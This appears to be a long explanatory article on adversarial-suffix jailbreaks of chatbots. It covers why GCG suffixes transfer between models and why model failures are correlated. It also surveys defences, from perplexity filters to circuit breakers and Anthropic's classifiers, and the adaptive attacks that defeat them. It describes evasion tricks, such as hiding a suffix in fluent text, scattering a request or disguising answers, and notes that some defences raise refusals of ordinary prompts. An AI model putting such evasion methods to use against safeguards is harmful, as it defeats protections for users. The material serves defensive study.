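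With more numbers, such an attack has even less chance of carrying over. If $Q$ is a random rotation and each list has $H$ numbers, the average size of the effect on the second model, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For a list of 4,096 numbers, this is just over 1%. Gupta and colleagues think this explains why images computed to attack one image-accepting chatbot have mostly failed against others. For the language model inside such a chatbot, an image acts like a change to its internal numbers, while text is an input that models share.

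Researchers tested whether suffixes transfer between 16 chatbots that accept images. They ran GCG on two chatbots at a time, without any picture, and tried the resulting suffix on the other 14. The same suffix could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the target. Transfer seemed stronger between chatbots built on the same language model, while a shared image component made little difference. These results are strikingly different from those for pictures on this kind of model.

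The proof is correct, but its assumption is close to its conclusion, since two models that compute exactly the same function must have the same weaknesses. Real chatbots agree on many ordinary prompts, but their training doesn't directly force them to agree on strings they haven't seen, which are the strings attackers use. So the argument shows that an attack can transfer between models with different internals, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT and Vicuna should behave alike on gibberish.

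Gupta's study and the one by Angell and colleagues are both compatible with the idea that models learn much the same relationships between texts but store them differently. Rotating a model's internal numbers leaves the distances between prompts unchanged, so Angell and colleagues' similarity measure would treat Gupta's rotated model as identical to the original.

### What refusal training adds

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied GCG suffixes in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 trials per model.

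They wanted to know which measurable properties of a request and a suffix predict success. The most important was how far the suffix pushes the model's activations away from the refusal direction $r$:

$$\Delta = a_{\text{request}} \cdot r - a_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot r$$

Here $a$ is the activation at the end of the prompt. With the other measured properties at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen and about 3 in Llama 3.2. The push was the strongest predictor in three of the four models. In Vicuna, how strongly the request initially activated the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other.

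Ball and colleagues also changed the search for Llama 3.2 to reward suffixes that produced a larger push. At the best setting, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 trials, but rewarding the push too strongly made the suffixes less effective than those found without the reward. The increase supports the idea that the push helps the suffixes work, though even the improved ones succeeded only about 2% of the time.

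Most of this work concerns transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between models for one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. When they moved suffixes from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push roughly quadrupled the odds of success. Too few suffixes worked in the opposite direction for the analysis to find any significant effect.

This asymmetry probably arises because Llama 3.2 is harder to break than Qwen, so a suffix that succeeds on it is strong enough to succeed on an easier model. Similarity alone can't explain the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. If so, an attacker would do best with a source model that resembles the target and is at least as hard to break.

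The push helps to explain what a successful suffix does, but not why the same suffix produces that push in two models. Ball's results would look much the same if each model had its own refusal mechanism and suffixes transferred for some other reason. A sharper test would measure each suffix's push in both models and check whether the suffixes with a large push in one also have a large push in the other.

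Refusal training may also prevent transfer. Saferpaca-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat were pretrained on the same text, yet suffixes that broke Saferpaca had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Separate runs on the same data

If models learn fragile features from their training text, two models trained on the same text should have similar weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained three base models on each of 25 text collections, then safety-trained each base model in two separate runs. The three base models for each collection differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. All the models had the same architecture and learned to refuse from the same safety data.

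The researchers sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model, collected 20 replies to each prompt, and recorded how often the model did not refuse. They then correlated these rates between models, correcting for the randomness of the replies.

| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Safety data, original training data and training run | 0.984 |
| Safety data and original training data | 0.811 |
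| Safety data only | 0.779 |

A new training run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and using different data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Which jailbreaks break a model depends a surprising amount on chance during its original training, and the choice of data matters much less than the shared-feature explanation suggests. The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall.

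A correlation of 0.779 is still high for models trained on different collections, partly because all models tend to refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues examined 1,212 prompts that combine 91 jailbreak templates with 300 requests. When they removed the average effect of each template and each request, the advantage of sharing a training run rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of what separately trained models have in common is therefore a general tendency to give in to certain templates and to answer certain requests.

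Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often and tested them on models trained on different data. Those models failed on these prompts 92% as often as the first model did. The single best template was less consistent. Of 91 templates, the best one on one model was still the best after a new training run in only 27% of pairs.

The models had at most a billion parameters, and the prompts were existing jailbreaks, not suffixes computed on one of the models. A computed suffix may depend more on the peculiarities of the model it was computed on, because a search can exploit them. The different collections of training text may also have overlapped or contained similar kinds of text, so the experiment can't rule out features common to nearly all written language.

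### From a shared string to a shared weakness

Zou and colleagues thought that some transfer might simply result from training language models on similar sources. The fact that one string breaks two models is not enough evidence that both have the same flaw.

Two fragile models could fail on the same string by coincidence. If a third of all random strings broke a chatbot, then about a third of the suffixes computed on some other model would break it too, with no connection between the two. The relevant comparison is

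$$P(\text{target complies} \mid \text{computed suffix}) \quad \text{against} \quad P(\text{target complies} \mid \text{random string})$$

The 2023 transfer test lacked this control, but random text is very unlikely to explain why the suffix worked on Claude 1, which refused every plain request. The suffix's success across separately trained models must therefore have some common cause.

The common cause could be something every useful chatbot has to learn, such as continuing a reply in the same spirit once it has opened agreeably, and not necessarily an error that several companies made. The models could also be directly linked. Companies train their models separately, but they draw on much of the same public text, use similar architectures and refusal methods, and sometimes train on another company's outputs. Their models are therefore separate only to a degree, and outsiders can't always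 tell how close two of them are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. On those questions, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

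Two models can share a weakness even if a suffix succeeds far more often on one than on the other. Suppose a suffix raises the log-odds of an agreeable opening by 6 in both. In the first model, they go from −5 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.7% to 73%. In the second, they go from −12 to −6, and the probability is still only 0.25%. Someone who sees only the replies would conclude that the suffix works on the first model and fails on the second, even though it shifted the log-odds equally in both. Claude 2 might have resisted because the suffixes hardly affected it, or because it started too far from complying for their effect to be enough, and only someone with access to its probabilities could tell which.

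The attacks succeed at different rates on different models, so a string that breaks one chatbot does not always break the others. Each model's refusal training and chance events in its original training also affect whether a string works, and they can outweigh what the models have in common.

### When several chatbots fail together

A common cause matters most when people rely on several models to make up for one another's failures. Suppose three chatbots each fail on 10% of a set of inputs. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on

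$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1% of the inputs. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, all three fail together on 10%, a hundred times as many. The individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so testing each chatbot separately can't distinguish them.

Even a partial overlap in failures removes most of the protection that independence would give. Suppose each chatbot fails on 10% of inputs, and half of those failures are on inputs that defeat all three, while the other half are independent. All three then fail together on just over 5% of inputs, about fifty times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent.

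Research suggests that different models often make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

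Separately trained models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were later known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some answers may have been in the training data, which complicates the comparison.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures shared failures in programming with a score that is 0 when failures are independent and positive when programs fail on the same inputs more often than that. Pairs of models scored from 0.80 to 2.40. Stronger models had more distinct failures, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear that models make more similar errors as they improve. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues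 combined programs from five models by majority vote and, because failures overlapped, got less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed.

These comparisons depend heavily on what counts as chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that apparent excess agreement can almost disappear if researchers choose a different baseline. In Kim's test, the baseline of 33% assumes that all three wrong options are equally attractive. Suppose instead that one of them is a common misconception that attracts 70% of wrong answers, while the others attract 15% each. Two independent models would then agree on

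$$0.70^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.54$$

or 54% of their shared mistakes, not far below the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed. This matters for explaining the agreement, but less for someone who uses one model to check another. If a tempting wrong answer misleads both, the check fails whether or not the models influenced each other.

There is less evidence about harmful behaviour. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides possible behaviours into a grid and compares the cells in which an automated attack succeeded on each of five models. The overlap between two models is the number of cells in which both failed, divided by the number in which at least one failed. It was 0.48 to 0.55 among three Anthropic models, 0.53 to 0.56 between those models and models from Meta and Mistral, and 0.69 between the Meta and Mistral models. In this small group, choosing models from different companies did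 not reduce the overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

The same caution applies to several developers' clean safety tests. Suppose there is an even chance that some type of attack works on all three companies' chatbots, and otherwise it works on none. If it does work, each company's testers have a 50% chance of finding it. Three independent clean tests would lower the probability that the attack works to

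$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5^3}{0.5 \times 0.5^3 + 0.5} \approx 0.11$$

But if all three companies use the same kind of test, so that either all of them find the attack or none does, three clean tests are worth no more than one:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5} \approx 0.33$$

None of the companies' published tests before July 2023 included computed strings, so passing another test of the same kind would have been little evidence that no working suffix existed. But when a suffix breaks one company's model, the other companies have a specific string to try on their own.

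## Blocking the strings and removing the weakness

A developer who learns that a suffix works on its chatbot can fix the problem in three ways. The quickest is to block that string. A broader fix is to block a whole kind of string, such as text that looks like gibberish. The most ambitious is to change the model so that it refuses a harmful request whatever an attacker appends.

As far as outsiders know, the companies did no more in July 2023 than block the specific strings. Claude's website apparently had a broader filter, but it was already in place when the researchers ran their tests.

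Blocking a known string hardly affects ordinary users, because nobody types one by accident. It also does little to stop anyone who can run the search again to find another.

### Filters for improbable text

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested a filter that rejects a prompt if its perplexity, which is high for unusual text, exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so every harmful request in the benchmark passed the filter when it had no suffix. The model still has to refuse those requests, since the filter only blocks text that might stop the model from refusing.

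An attacker could try to hide a suffix from this filter in a long, fluent message, because the filter averages over all the tokens. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens have an average log-perplexity of 3, a 20-token suffix has one of 8, and the threshold is 5. The whole prompt then scores

$$\frac{180 \times 3 + 20 \times 8}{200} = 3.5$$

and passes. A second version of the filter divides the prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window scores too high, which would catch this suffix. In tests with five open models, the windowed filter caught every GCG suffix, and the plain one missed 1% with one of the models.

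The trouble is false alarms. Jain and colleagues also ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of everyday tasks. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.29% of them and the windowed filter 8.87%. On a million ordinary prompts, this comes to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0629 = 62{,}900$$

false alarms for the plain filter and 88,700 for the windowed one. If another 100 prompts contained suffixes and the plain filter caught them all, only about one flagged prompt in 630 would be an attack.

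The number of false alarms depends on which model computes the perplexity. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the ordinary instructions with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco. A higher threshold would reduce these numbers but make the filter easier to evade. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one ordinary prompt in ten, and suggested using the filter only to decide which prompts need other defences.

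### Rewriting the prompt

One such defence is to paraphrase the prompt before it reaches the chatbot. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this, hoping the paraphrase would keep the request and drop the suffix. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing | Without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
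| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing prompts with GPT-3.5 removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It hardly helped Alpaca, an open model that complied with nearly every harmful request even without a suffix, because paraphrasing can't make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse. GPT-3.5 sometimes recognised a request as harmful and refused to paraphrase it, so an attacker may have to get past that model too.

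This defense gives ordinary users worse answers. Scores on AlpacaEval fell by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. A milder method, which splits some of the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces without changing the text, cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna only from 79% to 52%. It also made Vicuna slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests that had no suffix, presumably because the model had learned to refuse requests split into the usual tokens.

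The defence in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the suffixes being fragile. Replacing 10% of a suffix's characters at random cut its success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%. The defence makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It changes characters throughout the prompt because the location of any suffix is unknown. In the Llama 2 tests, an average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 10% of the prompt altered about nine characters of the suffix.

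A judge then decides which of the replies are jailbreaks, and the user gets one of the replies that agree with the majority. If each altered copy has a chance $\alpha$ of defeating the attack, and the number of copies $N$ is odd, the defence as a whole succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, one copy stops the attack 80% of the time, five copies 94% and nine copies 98%. But if most of the altered copies still jailbreak the model, adding more copies to the vote helps the attacker. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one copy stops the attack 20% of the time and nine copies only 2%.

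The method therefore works better against computed suffixes than against readable jailbreaks, which often still work after a few typing errors. With more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes and revises readable jailbreaks. Its success rate fell by only half on Vicuna and GPT-4, but by much more on GPT-3.5.

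Random changes also damage ordinary prompts. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls the trade-off unfavourable and looks for changes to the prompt that preserve its meaning.

The defence also requires more computation. Robey and colleagues argue that most of the burden falls on the attacker, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix and their defence typically needs no more than 20 per prompt. But an attacker can generate a suffix once and reuse it, while the company has to run the defence on every prompt, including harmless ones. With ten copies of each, a million ordinary prompts would require nine million additional runs of the model.

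### Changing the model

Filters and rewriting leave the model itself as easy to break as before. In adversarial training, widely considered the best defence for image classifiers, developers instead compute attacks during training and teach the model to resist them. This is practical for images because developers can quickly compute new attacks at every training step, but a GCG suffix can take hours to compute.

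Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this computation by using attacks that people had written for Anthropic's red-teaming project. They paired these attacks with refusals and made them a fifth of the training examples. Further training Alpaca this way reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 95% to 89% when they had no suffix, but it still complied with 95% of requests that had one. They also trained models to make the harmful replies in Anthropic's data less likely, but these models ended up repeating the same word for almost every prompt.

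Mazeika and colleagues found a cheaper way to train on computed suffixes, which they called R2D2. They kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually instead of starting afresh each time. In each of 500 training steps, the program took eight attacks from the pool, ran five steps of GCG on each against the current model, and then adjusted the model. For an attack $x$ with the agreeable opening $t$ as its target, the part of the loss that concerns the attack is

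$$-\log\big(1 - p(t \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log p(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

The first term of the training loss falls as the agreeable opening becomes less likely, and the second falls as a refusal becomes more likely. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, helps the model stay useful. Every 50 steps, the program replaced a fifth of the pool of attacks to keep them varied.

Computing 4,000 new suffixes at 20 minutes each would have taken one graphics processor about 1,300 hours. The whole training run used eight processors for 16 hours, or 128 processor-hours. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR.

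It is harder to tell how much ordinary ability R2D2 lost. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, which was built on the same base model, but a later paper reports 7.6 for what appears to be the same version of Mistral. R2D2's score is 8% or 21% lower, depending on which figure is used, and other differences in training may account for some of the gap.

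*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence that doesn't require training on attacks. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, three of the four people behind the 2023 suffixes, worked on it. They reasoned that because countless prompts can produce a harmful reply, disrupting the reply may be easier than recognising the prompts.

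To do this, they ran examples of harmful text through both the original model and the one in training, and compared the two models' activations, $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$. The training minimises

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\lVert h_{\text{new}} \rVert\, \lVert h_{\text{old}} \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from those it would normally use to continue it. A second loss keeps its activations on ordinary conversations close to those of the original model. When the trained model starts a harmful reply, it tends to become incoherent or refuse.

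The table shows each defence's attack success rates, in per cent, on HarmBench requests. TAP is related to PAIR, and its attacks here were computed on another model. In the last two rows, the attacker writes the start of the harmful reply or adjusts the numbers that represent the tokens.

| Attack | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, ordinary | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
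|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Supplied opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack R2D2 was trained on, and worse against all the others in the table. PAIR still broke R2D2 60% of the time, so a model can learn to resist gibberish and remain easy to jailbreak in plain English. Ordinary refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which an attacker can supply. When the attacker did so, Llama 3 complied 84.9% of the time, but only 3.3% of the time with circuit breakers.

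Llama 3's score on MT-Bench fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00, but the model refused more ordinary prompts. Its refusal rate on a collection of real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Mistral's rose less, from 2.0% to 3.4%.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to the attack in the last row, and the new version succeeded every time. This shows that the model could still produce the harmful replies and that the original test had used too weak an attack to reveal this. It doesn't show that a suffix would work as well, because the attack relies on adjusted embeddings, which nobody can type into a chatbot.

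### When attackers know about the defence

Image researchers had already proposed many detectors for adversarial pictures, but attackers who took the detectors into account defeated them, even when the detectors' weights were secret. Theoretical results also suggest that a good detector is as hard to build as a classifier that resists adversarial images without one.

At first, language models looked like an exception. Jain and colleagues gave GCG a second goal, low perplexity, alongside the original one:

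$$(1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}$$

GCG had trouble with this combined goal, although searches in image recognition usually handle such goals easily. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and with higher values they stopped working as jailbreaks. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens gave the best results. The attack then had a 52% success rate on the models, and 32% of suffixes passed the windowed filter. If the two outcomes were independent, about one attempt in six would have achieved both.

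The filter may have done well only because the search was weak, as Jain and colleagues acknowledged. Their paraphrasing defence held up less well. Using the weights of a paraphrasing model, they found a prompt that made the model return all ten tokens of an adversarial string unchanged. An attacker without those weights would find this much harder.

Robey and colleagues also attacked their own defence by running GCG on a simplified stand-in for it, and found the resulting suffixes no stronger than ordinary ones. But a well-written role-play jailbreak can get past random character changes or a perplexity filter without any suffix, because it has low perplexity and can still work with a few wrong letters.

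Two later studies suggest that the early optimism resulted mostly from weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. On a selected subset, human attackers together succeeded in every case and automated search in 69%. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new search algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier methods at attacking open-weight models.

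The lesson from image recognition has therefore largely held for language models. One difference is that programs alone were enough to defeat image defences, while skilled people are still among the most effective attackers of chatbots. Stopping GCG is a useful test of a defence, but it shows little about whether the defence would stop an attacker who knows how it works.

### Checking the answer as well as the question

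Companies can also put another check around the model, since it will sometimes fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the reply as the model writes it, estimates after each token how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if that likelihood gets too high.

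Both classifiers are language models. To train them, the researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and had another model generate examples of each. For chemistry, the list permits explanations of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. The researchers also translated and paraphrased the examples and added known kinds of jailbreak.

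A suffix may still get the model to begin a harmful answer, but the second classifier judges the answer by its content and can block it. According to Sharma and colleagues, this counters GCG and many other jailbreaks. An attacker could evade this check by asking for the answer in code, so the researchers trained the first classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a server error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

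This prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of types that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. People spent thousands of hours testing the prototype, but the evidence for the later version comes from automated tests.

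*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got past this type of system by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier had not seen. These tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

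The researchers replaced the separate checks with one classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the new one had 2 in 226,000. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious failures on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The time needed to find an attack may be better evidence of progress. The only attack that got the new design to answer all eight questions took 100 hours to find, while four such attacks on the old design took an average of 27 hours, though a single case is also weak evidence.

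The final system first checks every exchange with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and so adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier. Over 1,700 hours, testers found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Testers in the paid programme had also found none against an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later broke that version with considerable effort and automated tools.

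The table applies the published rates to a million ordinary prompts.

| Defence | Measured rate | Prompts affected per million |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity filter | 8.87% flagged | 88,700 |
| Plain perplexity filter | 6.29% flagged | 62,900 |
| Circuit breakers on Llama 3 | 4.0 points more refusals | 40,000 |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points more refusals | 3,800 |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | 0.05% flagged | 500 |

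The researchers used different collections of prompts, so small differences between their results would mean little, but the results vary widely. Anthropic's classifiers also have an easier task in one respect, because they look for a few dangerous subjects that ordinary users seldom raise, while a perplexity filter reacts to any odd text, including harmless prompts that are badly spelled. But this narrow focus means the classifiers offer no protection against a suffix attached to a request on another subject, such as a request for a fraudulent email.

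### The position in 2026

Current models seem to resist fixed, strange-looking input much better than they resist attackers who adjust to their replies. The Italian institute AI4I tested two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three other models rechecked every apparent success. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that both models resisted most attacks, including nearly all that disguised the request in a fixed way. Most successes came from attacks that kept revising the prompt.

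The result is encouraging about odd text in general, but it is only indirect evidence about computed suffixes, which don't disguise the request. Measuring how much of the 2023 weakness remains would require testing fresh suffixes computed on recent open models. Even a perfect score on that test would be little evidence that a model resists readable jailbreaks, as R2D2's results against PAIR had shown.

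Developers' reports increasingly cover attackers who adapt. Anthropic's tests in a 2026 system card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, include adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding failures. These tests concern prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page or file for an AI agent to read. A successful attack can make the agent act against the user's interests.

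Companies also measure resistance in different ways. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and notes that Anthropic gives success rates for campaigns of 200 attempts. If each independent attempt against a model has a 1% chance of success, a campaign of 200 has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. One report could therefore truthfully give the model's attack success rate as 1% and another as 87%. An attacker who learns from each refusal might need fewer attempts.
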